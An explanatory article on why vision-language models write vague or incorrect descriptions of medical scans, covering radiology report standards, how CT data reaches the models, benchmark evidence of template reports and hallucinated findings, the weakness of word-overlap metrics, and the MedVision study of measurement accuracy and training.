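# Why multimodal language models describe medical images vaguely, and how measured features are used to correct this

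## What should a description of a medical image say, and how does a language model produce one?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. Given a CT scan or a chest X-ray, it can write a description in the style of a radiology report. Researchers have built many such models for medicine. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 publications on AI for three-dimensional scans alone. The models' descriptions are usually fluent but often too general. A model may name the right organ and the right kind of abnormality but leave out the details doctors act on, which are the abnormality's size, exact location, severity and implications for the patient.

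### What a radiologist puts in a report

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, writes a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format for this report. It starts with the patient's details and the reason for the scan, followed by the body. The main part of the body is the *findings*, which describe the radiologist's observations in anatomical and pathological terms. The body also notes anything that limited the examination, answers the referring doctor's question, and compares the scan with any earlier ones. The *impression*, or conclusion, then gives a specific diagnosis if possible, a list of alternatives (the differential diagnosis) where appropriate, and any further tests that would help settle the diagnosis.

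An impression can be vague because it is too long or too short. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) describes a few likely possibilities as more useful than a textbook list.

A report's layout also matters, up to a point. *Large language models for structured reporting in radiology* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese experiment in which 30 doctors worked from 159 liver ultrasound reports, either in the original free text or reorganised by GPT-4 under fixed headings. With the reorganised reports, the doctors' diagnostic accuracy rose from 73% to 79%, and their time fell from 20 minutes to 17. They still complained of missing detail on specific features, and reorganising a report cannot add measurements that were never made.

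### One liver lesion, two descriptions

Here are two invented descriptions of the same lesion, an area of abnormal tissue.

> A lesion is seen in the liver.

> A 22 mm lesion lies in segment VI of the liver. It has a sharp margin and a uniform density of 8 Hounsfield units, with no wall thickening or internal partitions. It has not grown since last year's scan. This is most likely a simple cyst and needs no follow-up.

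(Surgeons divide the liver into eight numbered segments. Hounsfield units express density on CT, with water at 0.)

A doctor who receives the longer description can tell the patient that the lesion is harmless and order no further tests, while one who receives the short description has to open the images, call the radiologist or order another scan to be safe. Extra tests carry risks. Gore, Pickhardt and colleagues (2017), in *Management of Incidental Liver Lesions on CT*, put the risk of complications from a liver biopsy at about 0.5% and the risk of death at about 0.05%. Scans done for other reasons find liver lesions in as many as 30% of people over 40, and most of these lesions are benign.

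In their advice for the American College of Radiology, Gore and colleagues list eight things for a radiologist to consider reporting: size, density, evenness, response to injected contrast dye, margin, number of lesions, growth and location. Their recommendations depend on a few of these and on whether the patient is at high risk. High-risk patients are those with cirrhosis, another liver risk factor or a cancer that tends to spread to the liver.

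| The lesion on CT | Low-risk patient | High-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | Usually nothing | MRI in 3 to 6 months |
| 1 cm or more, clearly benign features | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 cm or more, suspicious features | Prompt MRI | Prompt MRI, or perhaps biopsy if large and highly suspicious |
| 1 cm or more, evenly bright soon after contrast, no later images | MRI only above 1.5 cm | Prompt MRI |

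"A lesion is seen in the liver" fits every row. In the longer description, a change to one detail can change the advice. If the density were 60 units instead of 8 on a scan taken after contrast, the finding would be a suspicious lesion that needs a prompt MRI, not a cyst. If that lesion were only 7 mm, a healthy patient would need nothing further, but a patient with colon cancer would need an MRI within months.

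Other items on the list make a diagnosis more or less likely but don't settle it. A year without growth favours a benign lesion. Location helps because fat deposits near the gallbladder can look like lesions. Density isn't conclusive either. Gore and colleagues treat a uniform, sharply edged lesion between −10 and +20 units as a cyst in a low-risk patient, but some cancers, including ovarian cancer, can spread to the liver as fluid-filled lesions in the same range. The patient's risk group is not in the image, so a usable impression also needs the clinical history.

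Some diseases have no single lesion to measure, so a description gives a severity grade instead of a diameter. For example, one test in Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) uses a five-step scale for diabetic eye disease, from none to proliferative, the most advanced stage.

### A scan as a grid of numbers

A CT scan reaches the computer as a stack of slices, each a grid of numbers. One element of the stack is a voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel. The stored numbers mean little until software converts them, and *CT-VDETR* (2026), a paper on finding injuries in CT scans, gives the standard formula:

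HU = raw value × slope + intercept

The scan file stores the slope and intercept as metadata. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a raw value of 1032 becomes 8 Hounsfield units (HU). On this scale, air is −1000, water is 0, and dense bone and metal can exceed +1000 (*RIQE*, 2026, a paper on CT image quality). The scale makes density comparable between patients. MRI has no equivalent, so its brightness values are meaningful only relative to the rest of the same scan.

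The file also records the voxel spacing, the physical size of one voxel in millimetres, which is needed to convert a count of voxels into a size. A lesion 14 voxels wide measures 14 mm if the spacing is 1.0 mm and 9.8 mm if it is 0.7 mm, and these widths are on opposite sides of the table's 1 cm threshold. Volume also depends on the spacing. *CT-VDETR* resampled its scans to voxels of 2 × 1 × 1 mm, or 2 cubic millimetres each. At that spacing, the invented 22 mm cyst, if it is a sphere, fills about 2,800 voxels, or 5.6 millilitres.

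### From pixels to words

A typical vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The vision encoder (here called the image encoder) turns the image into lists of numbers, and the projector converts those lists into a form the language model can use. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how MedGemma 1.5, a medical model that Google released with downloadable weights, processes a CT scan.

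**Slicing and resizing.** MedGemma's image encoder accepts only flat colour images, so software cuts the volume into cross-sections and rescales each one to 896 × 896 pixels. Google's team capped the input at 85 slices and sampled longer scans at even intervals. A scan of 340 slices 1 mm apart loses three of every four slices, and a 7 mm lesion appears on only one or two of the rest. After rescaling, a lesion's width in pixels no longer gives its width in millimetres, because slices 300 mm and 450 mm across both end up 896 pixels wide. The same lesion looks 50% wider on the narrower slice.

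The encoder learned from images with 256 brightness levels per colour channel, but CT values span about 2,000 Hounsfield units (HU). The team therefore puts three versions of each slice into the red, green and blue channels. Red covers −1024 to 1024 HU, at 8 HU per brightness level. Green covers the soft-tissue range from −135 to 215 HU, at about 1.4 HU per level, and blue covers 0 to 80 HU, for the brain and fresh bleeding. The 30 HU range for a liver cyst spans fewer than four levels of red but about 22 of green, so this step preserves soft-tissue density fairly well.

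**Patches and the image encoder.** MedGemma 1.5 has the same architecture as Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose open model. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3's encoder divides an image into 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in total, each 14 pixels square. It computes a list of numbers for each patch, taking the other patches into account. The encoder's training determines what those numbers capture. For the first MedGemma, Google tuned the encoder on more than 33 million medical images paired with text. Of these, 32.6 million were microscope images of tissue, and only about 635,000 were of other kinds, including CT slices.

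Next the model pools the 4,096 lists into 256 and projects them into the same numerical space that the language model uses for words. Each of the 256 results is a visual token, so a full input of 85 slices produces 21,760 tokens. On a slice 360 mm across, one token stands for a square about 22 mm wide, the size of the whole invented cyst. A token can still carry information about smaller details, because it is a long list of numbers and the encoder has already mixed information between patches. But the language model gets all its information about the image from these tokens. Ye and colleagues write that the encoder sets "an upper bound on the visual evidence" available later. Some of the systems in their review encode the volume as a single three-dimensional object instead of slicing it, which takes much more computation.

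**Word-by-word output.** The language model now has one sequence of visual tokens and text, and it extends that sequence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial on these models, describes the calculation, which amounts to

$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v)$$

where *v* stands for the visual tokens and each *t* is a piece of text. Suppose the text so far is "The lesion measures". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and "22 mm" follows if the image and the preceding words make it the likeliest continuation. Nothing in this process counts voxels or multiplies by a spacing. "A lesion is seen in the liver" can also be a highly probable sentence, which is part of the reason for vague wording.

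Other systems vary the early steps. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) tested models on radiology tasks by sending each CT slice in a separate request, with one slice every 5 mm and at most 48 per scan. It sent each slice twice, once with the contrast set for lung and once for the soft tissue of the central chest. For yes-or-no questions, it used the highest probability from any slice. A model that receives slices one at a time cannot follow a lesion from one slice to the next.

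Among general-purpose models, Claude processes an image in patches 28 pixels square, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, so a CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 361 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches. Neither company's models process image metadata, so they receive the voxel spacing only if the user types it into the prompt. Both companies warn customers that their models are not meant for interpreting CT scans.

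### Measuring first, and scoring the result

Alternatively, separate software first marks the lesion on the original scan and computes its diameter, volume, density and location as named values. The language model then reasons over those values and writes the report, a role that Ye and colleagues call "a reasoning and communication layer".

Marking the lesion means producing a segmentation mask, a map of which voxels belong to it. On the 2 × 1 × 1 mm grid, the mask of the invented cyst marks about 2,800 voxels. Researchers score masks, measurements and finished reports using a few metrics.

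| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score | Overlap of a predicted and a reference mask, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical): twice the shared voxels, divided by the sum of the two masks | Two masks of 100 voxels share 80: 160 / 200 = 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | Share of real lesions that the system finds | It finds 8 of 10 real lesions: 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of reported lesions that are real | It reports 16 lesions and 8 are real: 50% |
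| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing | Of 100 such pairs, it ranks 85 correctly: 0.85 |
| Mean relative error | Average size of the error, as a percentage of the true value | Lesions of 10 and 20 mm come out as 12 and 18 mm: errors of 20% and 10%, mean 15% |
| Factuality score | How far the separate claims in a generated report agree with a reference report; exact rules vary | 7 of 10 claims agree: 0.70 |

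Some papers report intersection over union instead of Dice. It divides the number of shared voxels by the number of voxels in either mask, so the pair of masks in the table scores 80 / 120, or 0.67. This is lower than the Dice score for the same masks, so a reader needs to know which measure a paper uses.

Volume error and Dice score can also give opposite results for the same lesion. A mask of exactly the right volume in the wrong part of the liver has a volume error of zero, the best possible, and a Dice score of zero, the worst possible. An average error also doesn't show how much harm the errors do. Overestimating a 40 mm lesion by 15% gives 46 mm, which changes nothing under the liver guidance, but overestimating a 9 mm lesion by 15% gives more than 10 mm, which moves it to a different row of the guidance.

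## In what ways do the models' descriptions fall short?

A model's description of a scan can be too general or wrong. If a scan shows a 22 mm liver cyst, "A lesion is seen in the liver" is true but gives a doctor little to act on, while "A 40 mm tumour lies in segment II" is detailed but false. Researchers call false content hallucination. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines it as content that lacks adequate support in the image or conflicts with it. Such content can still be fluent and medically plausible.

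Five failures recur in the studies. This is how each would look for the invented cyst:

| Failure | Example | Is the text true? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that fits almost any scan | "There are changes in the liver." | Yes |
| Missing size, place or severity | "A lesion is seen in the liver." | Yes |
| A finding without its diagnostic meaning | "A 22 mm lesion of 8 Hounsfield units lies in segment VI." | Yes |
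| A finding the image does not support | "There is a cyst in segment VI and a second lesion in segment II." | No |
| An abnormality passed over as normal | "The liver is normal." | No |

A single description can have several of these faults. For example, a stock report that calls every organ normal fits most healthy patients but misses the disease in patients who are ill.

Error schemes for generated reports differ in which kinds of vagueness they count. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) counts a location or size as an error if it is missing, invented or inaccurate. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) scores the visual evidence for each disease from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.6, leaving the disease out is an omission, and mentioning it only in uncertain language is hedging. If the score is 0.2 or less, asserting the disease is a contradiction. These rules do not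 penalize "there is a nodule" for giving no size or location.

### Stock reports and missed disease

The clearest evidence of generic wording comes from chest CT. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four published models on 1,564 scans from a public collection. CT-CHAT produced the same report, describing a normal chest, for 452 scans (28.9%). SAMF repeated one normal report 325 times, and six texts made up 80% of its output. Among the radiologists' reports, the most common text appeared 13 times, and 1,204 different texts made up 80% of the total.

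Many of the patients were not healthy, so repeating a normal report missed real findings. Fluid around the heart was present in 112 of the scans, but SAMF and a third model, Reg2Rg, mentioned it in none of them, CT-CHAT in one, and the fourth model, HULU-Med, in six. The models did better on common findings, but their sensitivity was still only 19% to 30%. The software that extracted the findings from each report could have made errors, but repeating the extraction for CT-CHAT with three other language models gave similarly low scores.

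HULU-Med had an average sensitivity of 17%, even though 99% of its reports were distinct. Varied wording is therefore weak evidence that a report describes the patient. *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the diversity of a model's vocabulary as a check on clinical specificity. This check would catch SAMF, but HULU-Med comes close to the radiologists on some diversity measures.

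A description that names a disease can also be generic. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same slice of a lower-back MRI. One of the smaller models wrote only that "the scan indicates moderate degenerative changes", which would fit a large share of adults with back pain. The radiologist had reported bulging discs at three named levels, pressing on the sac that surrounds the nerves.

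### Missing size, place and severity

*RadMatch* (2026) pairs each finding in a generated report with the same finding in the radiologist's report and then checks the details, which separates vague descriptions from missed lesions. Radiologists gave 1,852 sizes for the findings that the CT model NV-Reason-CT reported, and the model's reports included 13 of them (0.7%). Another model, nnFoundationViT, included most of the sizes in its reports but got only 58% right, so including more measurements doesn't necessarily make a report better.

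Location can be missing in a less obvious way. Palau and colleagues also asked models to list the affected discs for each type of problem, across the six lowest levels of the spine. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of diseased discs a model flags and the share of healthy discs it clears. Guessing gives 50%, and the models scored 50% to 57%. The larger MedGemma model flagged 74% of the diseased discs at L4-L5, a level where disc disease is common, but only 2% of those at L1-L2, three levels higher. It also flagged about two thirds of the healthy discs at L4-L5. A report that names L4-L5 looks specific, but if the model names that level for most patients, the location tells a doctor very little. (The models saw only one slice, whereas a radiologist reads the whole scan.)

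It is unclear whether a more demanding prompt would help. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test on chest X-rays, prompts models to be specific about locations, severity and notable features. Palau and colleagues varied the length of their prompt and found no consistent improvement, but they measured this with text-similarity scores, which barely change when a location is wrong.

One of the broadest tests of how models describe severity and fine visual detail concerns image quality. In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to describe faults such as noise, motion blur and metal streaks in five types of medical image. GPT-4o scored each description from 0 to 2 on several scales. Completeness measures how much of the important visible information the description covers. Preciseness measures whether the description agrees with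 the experts' reference, so it is closer to correctness than its name suggests. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model on both scales.

| | Completeness | Preciseness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single images | 1.195 | 1.118 |
| Human experts, single images | 1.524 | 1.483 |
| GPT-5, comparing two images | 1.293 | 1.556 |
| Human experts, comparing two images | 1.653 | 1.682 |

Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored lower than GPT-5 on single images, with completeness scores from 0.765 to 1.109. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 72% correct for clean images, 67% for images with severe faults and 56% for images with mild faults.

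GPT-4o's scores are reasonably trustworthy here, since they matched those of three specialists in 83% of checks for completeness and 87% for preciseness. The test can show that models leave out visible detail even when nobody asks them for a diagnosis. But it contains no disease, so it can't measure how often they leave out the size of a tumour, and a model that overlooks faint noise might still describe a large mass well.

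### Findings without their meaning

A description can include the right finding but give the wrong diagnosis or none. *RadMatch* measured how often models gave the right diagnosis for clinically significant findings they had described. The five best chest X-ray models did so for 74% to 91% of these findings on one large dataset, and the five best CT models did so for 64% to 82% on a set of abdominal scans.

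*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps a model takes from image to diagnosis, as well as its final answer. It has 1,079 questions, each with its own image, from 24 types of examination. The model's steps are compared with a reference chain of reasoning for each question, which doctors and students checked. The chain covers the type of image, its key visual features, the conclusion, and any further analysis such as causes or treatment.

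In one example, a model described the shape of a blood cell's nucleus but neglected the granules in the surrounding fluid, which were the defining feature. A doctor could agree with that description and still not know which cell it was. In another, a model treated two secondary features, a narrow angle at the front of the eye and deposits on the iris, as the main evidence and wrongly concluded that the patient had angle-closure glaucoma. That diagnosis would have led to the wrong treatment. These cases were chosen to illustrate errors, so they don't show how common such errors are.

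Across all questions, 64% of GPT-5's reasoning steps matched the reference, but they covered only 48% of the reference steps, because GPT-5 often skipped straight to an answer. The low coverage therefore partly reflects how much GPT-5 wrote down. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of the final answer for 15 of 18 models, by as much as 8 percentage points.

GPT-5's medical knowledge seems much stronger than its reading of images. Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* that it correctly answered 95% of sample questions from the US medical licensing exams. On EMBED, a set of mammograms, its accuracy ranged from 52.5% for distorted tissue to 64.5% for masses. It judged malignancy correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with a published 82.3% for Mammo-CLIP, a specialised model tested under a different set-up. It did better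 on pathology images, scoring 70.9% on a general question set and 71.7% on microscope images of breast tissue.

These were all multiple-choice questions. The options already contain the specific terms, so a model can't give a vague answer, and Florea and colleagues note that they left out descriptive questions. Their results are evidence about whether GPT-5 can match the right label to an image, but not about whether it would use that label unprompted in a report.

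### Findings the image does not support

General-purpose models often have the opposite problem from the stock CT reports, giving plenty of detail that may be wrong. In the spine example from Palau and colleagues, GPT-5 described severe narrowing of the spinal canal and one vertebra slipping forward over the next. It correctly reported the bulging disc at L4-L5, but the radiologist's report does not mention a slipped vertebra. MAIRA-2, a model built for chest X-rays, did worse. It described clear lungs on a scan of the lower back, then a fracture that had reduced one vertebra to half its height, which the radiologist had not reported either.

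In *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted such claims. They turned 24 published case reports into dialogues. In each, a model received the patient's history, examination and routine test results, then the images one at a time, and finally the decisive laboratory findings. It had to describe each image without seeing the caption. Software split the descriptions of the 86 images into separate observations and matched them to those in the original articles.

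| | o4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for image findings | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Coherence of the reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.54 | 4.29 |
| Usefulness of the reasoning (1 to 5) | 2.29 | 2.12 |

F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number, which is low if either is low. The matching was lenient, so a correct observation counted even if it was broader or less exact than the article's. The models still missed about 60% of the findings.

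The models probably made fewer false claims than the low positive predictive values suggest. A case report mentions only the features that matter to the case, so a model may correctly describe something the report leaves out. Even the reference dialogues, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the articles, had a positive predictive value of only 0.62. Another language model, GPT-5.1, did the matching and gave the ratings, with no formal scoring by doctors. The two models tested date from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Published tests of report writing by models released since July 2026 are scarce.

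Some claims about an image don't seem to depend on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested medical reasoning models and found that 68% to 74% of responses contained claims about what the image showed. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer whatever the image contained.

Physicians have also found unsupported statements in model-written chest X-ray reports. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), two physicians assessed 22 pairs of reports, each with one from a base model and one from an improved version. All 22 base reports and 20 of the improved ones contained at least one incorrect or unsupported statement. An unsupported comparison with an earlier scan appeared in 21 base reports and 9 improved ones. The sample is small, and the team could not independently confirm exactly which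 files the physicians had seen.

### Why a fluent report can score well

Many studies score a generated report with metrics that compare its words with those of a radiologist's report but don't check it against the image. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR count shared words or sequences of words in different ways. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can count as a near match.

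Take an invented report by a radiologist:

> The heart is normal in size. The airways are open. There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. No pleural effusion.

Two models write their own versions of a radiologist's text. The simplest measure of overlap is the share of a model's words that also appear in the radiologist's text, with each of the radiologist's words matched at most once.

| Generated text | Shared words |
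|---|---|
| "The heart is normal in size. The airways are open. There is no nodule in the right upper lobe. No pleural effusion." | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| "Nodule of 9 mm in the right upper lobe. Heart size normal, airways clear, no fluid around the lungs." | 14 of 19 (74%) |

The text that wrongly rules out the nodule scores much higher. Measures that reward longer matching sequences would widen the gap, because it copies whole sentences. Much of a typical report describes normal organs in standard phrases, so a model that has learned them gets most of the available credit without describing any disease.

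Palau and colleagues tested BERTScore by altering real reports. Reversing a finding, for example from "disc herniation is present" to "no disc herniation is present", lowered the score by 6.6%, and moving findings to the wrong disc level lowered it by 5.3%. Superficial changes, such as adding a standard header, lowered it by 11.5%. Replacing words with supposed synonyms lowered it by 6.6%, the same as reversing the diagnosis. The synonym result is weaker evidence than the header result, because one of the supposed synonyms for a disc bulge was a disc protrusion, which spine specialists treat as a different finding. BERTScore also barely separated the models. MAIRA-2, which had described lungs on a spine scan, averaged 89.7 out of 100, while GPT-5 averaged 91.1 on the same patients.

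Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that systems with higher word overlap tended to detect disease less accurately. The correlation with detection F1 was −0.91 for METEOR and −0.78 for one version of BLEU. These correlations come from only five systems, and the team's own system, by far the most accurate, probably accounts for much of the pattern. Still, CT-CHAT had the highest BLEU and METEOR scores of the five, even though it gave more than a quarter of patients the same normal report.

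Counting errors instead of words has its own bias, because it can favour the vague reports that doctors find least useful. *RadMatch* compared 41 runs of CT models with a stock template report and found 38 of them reliably worse than the template, by up to 3.2 significant errors per report. This is partly because the models performed poorly, but the template also makes few specific claims, so it has few chances to be wrong about size, place or severity.

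Human experts can judge the descriptions instead, but researchers don't always ask them to. In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) audited 13 representative studies and found that four included evaluation by human experts. Some of the 13 concerned other tasks, such as matching images to text. Researchers even more rarely ask radiologists to judge whether a true statement is too general to act on. The most direct evidence of vagueness so far comes from counts of missing details, such as the 1,839 sizes that NV-Reason-CT left out.

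## How well can the models measure what is in an image?

A size can be missing from a report because the model doesn't usually write sizes or because it has no reliable number to write. Asking for the number directly helps show which is the cause. When researchers do this, most vision-language models measure poorly, even when the prompt names the lesion and gives the scale of the image.

Early tests barely covered measurement. *Beyond the Hype* (Nan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced RadVUQA, a benchmark built from CT and MRI scans with labelled organs. In its quantitative reasoning category, models had to identify the largest structure in the image. GPT-4o did best on CT, averaging 2.54 on a scale of 1 to 5 for open answers and getting 60% of the multiple-choice questions right. But a model that knows some anatomy can often guess that the liver is the largest organ in view, so even a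 high score would have been weak evidence that it could measure anything.

### The MedVision benchmark

*MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) asks models to give numerical measurements. It combines 22 public datasets with about 29,000 CT, MRI, PET, ultrasound and X-ray scans in total. Experts had already drawn segmentation masks or marked landmarks on these images, and the team kept only datasets whose files record the physical spacing. Code then calculated the true values for three tasks from the masks and landmarks.

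| Task | What the model must return | Source of the true value | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Corners of a box around a named organ or lesion | Box fitted to the mask on that slice | 13,400 on anatomy, 8,500 on lesions |
| Lesion size | Longest and shortest diameter in mm | Axes of an ellipse fitted to the mask | About 2,000 |
| Angles and distances | One number in degrees or mm | Geometry of landmarks placed by people | 960 angles, 1,100 distances |

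The lesions are in the brain, kidney, liver and lymph nodes, among other places. The landmarks come from side-view X-rays of the head and, for some of the distances, from MRI of the fetal brain. The dataset has since grown to 31 sources, according to MedVision's documentation, but the published scores still use the first version of the annotations.

The test is easier than reading a scan in one respect. The model receives a single slice that contains the target, and the prompt specifies what to measure, for example a kidney tumour. The team also dropped very small regions and, so that the model never has to choose between lesions, slices where the target appears more than once.

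The prompt for the size, angle and distance tasks also gives the image's width and height in pixels and the size of one pixel in millimetres. Each model resizes images in its own way, which changes the pixel size. Suppose a slice 360 mm across has 512 pixels per side, so one pixel is 0.70 mm. If a model enlarges the slice to 896 pixels per side, one pixel becomes 0.40 mm. The invented 22 mm cyst is then 55 pixels wide, and multiplying 55 by the original 0.70 mm gives 38 mm. Yao and colleagues therefore adjusted the pixel size in the prompt to match each model's resizing.

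The prompt then asks the model to work in steps. It first estimates the two ends of the lesion's longest diameter as fractions of the image's width and height, and then applies the usual distance formula:

$$\text{length} = \sqrt{\big((x_2 - x_1)\,W s_w\big)^2 + \big((y_2 - y_1)\,H s_h\big)^2}$$

Here *W* and *H* are the image's width and height in pixels, and $s_w$ and $s_h$ are the pixel's width and height in millimetres. On the 360 mm slice, ends at (0.300, 0.400) and (0.350, 0.435) are 18 mm apart horizontally and 12.6 mm apart vertically, so the diameter is 22 mm. If the model places the second end's horizontal coordinate at 0.360 instead of 0.350, an error of 1% of the image's width, the diameter becomes 25 mm, which is 14% larger.

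### Results for off-the-shelf models

Yao and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models as released. The table shows mean relative errors for five of these and for MedVision-V0, which the team trained.

| Model | Lesion size | Sizes within 10% of the truth | Distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVision-V0 (7 billion parameters) | 26.0% | 23.5% | 6.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 72.6% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 428% |
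| GLM-4.6V (106 billion) | 107% | 4.1% | 41.5% | 323% |
| MiniMax-M3 (428 billion) | 108% | 5.6% | 30.4% | 477% |
| MedGemma (27 billion) | 1,905% | 0.5% | 8,616% | 1,025% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 7,681% | 0.7% | 96,542% | 725% |

On lesion size, Gemma 4 was the only off-the-shelf model with a mean relative error below 100%, the error a program would get by answering 0 mm to every question.

The largest errors are in scale. InternVL3, another general-purpose model, estimated kidney tumour lengths with a median of 5,590 mm, when the true median was 38 mm. It gave answers of this size whatever the image showed. Models built for medicine did no better as a group than general-purpose ones, and the best results came from recent general-purpose models.

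Relative error makes mistakes on small angles look worse than they are. A mistake of 5 degrees is 6% of an 82-degree angle but 167% of a 3-degree one. In absolute terms, the off-the-shelf models were still wrong by 18 degrees or more on average, compared with 4.7 degrees for MedVision-V0.

The models also had difficulty locating lesions. Gemma 4, again the best of the 17, had an average F1 of 18%, where F1 is the Dice score of the model's box and the true box. A single metric can be misleading. For example, the smaller MedGemma model drew boxes around much of the image, so they covered 78% of the true box on average, but only 4% of the area inside them belonged to the target.

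Bad formatting explains little of the error. When a model's answer did not follow the required format, a second language model searched the response for a stated answer, and code checked that the numbers appeared in the text. This raised the share of usable answers on lesion size from 82% to 95%, and the errors above were measured after this step.

### Closed models

The paper covers only open-weight models, because running commercial models on the whole benchmark would cost too much. For the MedVision project page, the team ran two commercial models on 750 of the lesion-size questions, using the same prompts.

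| Model | Mean relative error | Sizes within 10% of the truth | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVision-V0 | 26.9% | 24.1% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 23.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.9% | 18.1% | 79.2% |

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini both did much better than any off-the-shelf open model in the paper. Claude was within 10% of the truth almost as often as the model trained for the task, so the gap between their averages comes from Claude's larger misses. Gemini's share of close answers is low partly because it often used up its output limit on reasoning before answering. When it did answer, it was within 10% about 23% of the time. Both developers have released newer models since.

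An earlier study, *Accuracy and reproducibility of large language model measurements of liver metastases* (Sugawara, Takada and Kato, 2025), compared closed models with radiologists on CT scans of 83 patients who each had one liver tumour that had spread from the bowel. A radiologist picked the slice where the tumour was widest, and the file name gave the pixel size. In May and June 2025 the team asked three models for the tumour's longest diameter, then asked again at least a week later. They scored agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of measurements are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

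| | Agreement with radiologists | Agreement with its own repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Radiologists | 0.95 (with each other) | 0.98 |

Claude 4 Opus tended to answer between 20 and 40 mm whatever the tumour's real size, which looks like a guess at a typical metastasis. The errors from o3 averaged close to zero, but it could give quite different diameters for the same image a week apart. In a patient having repeat scans, that difference would look like the tumour growing or shrinking. The first column slightly overstates the models' accuracy, because the team averaged each model's two answers before comparing them with the radiologists.

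These tests all give the model the right slice, and finding the lesion in a full scan is harder. *LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the scans of cancer patients, the ability to write and run code, and five specialised imaging models to call. Claude's F1 for detecting the lesions was only 41%, although a more structured system built on the same model reached 78%.

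### Training a model to measure

MedVision-V0 starts from Qwen2.5-VL, the 7-billion-parameter model in the last row of the first results table. Yao and colleagues trained it in two stages on 121,000 examples, all of them axial slices, the horizontal cross-sections in which radiologists usually view CT. The examples consisted of 110,000 detection questions, 5,500 size questions, and 5,500 angle or distance questions. Because the last two groups were small, the team sampled them more often than their share of the examples.

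In the first stage, the model learned to produce worked answers. For each question, code filled a template with the true endpoints, the pixel size, each step of the arithmetic and the final length. All the numbers came from the masks, so no radiologist had to write the reasoning.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. For sizes, angles and distances the score was

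$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{process}} \times r_{\text{answer}}$$

The first term rewards a readable layout. The process term rewards correct intermediate steps, mainly landmark positions, and the answer term rewards a correct final number. Each accuracy score is $e^{-\text{error}}$, so an exact value scores 1 and a size wrong by 26% scores 0.77.

Yao and colleagues multiplied the last two terms, the scores for the answer and the process, so that a correct answer reached by luck would score lower. For example, a model that states exactly the right diameter but places the endpoints poorly might have a process score of 0.6. The product is then 0.6, whereas adding the terms would give the model the full point for its answer. In the team's comparison, multiplying gave a lower error than adding for angles (41.9% against 48.1%) but made almost no difference for lesion size.

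Most of the improvement came from the worked answers, which cut Qwen's error on lesion size from 7,681% to 28.6%. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 26.0%. Much of the first drop must come from learning to convert fractions of an image into sensible millimetres. The same worked answers also helped other models, cutting the error from 72.6% to 28.1% for Gemma 4 and from 1,905% to 42.1% for the larger MedGemma.

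The error varied widely around the 26.0% average. It was 13% for one kind of brain tumour, 28% for kidney tumours and 33% for liver tumours. A 33% error on the invented 22 mm cyst would be about 7 mm.

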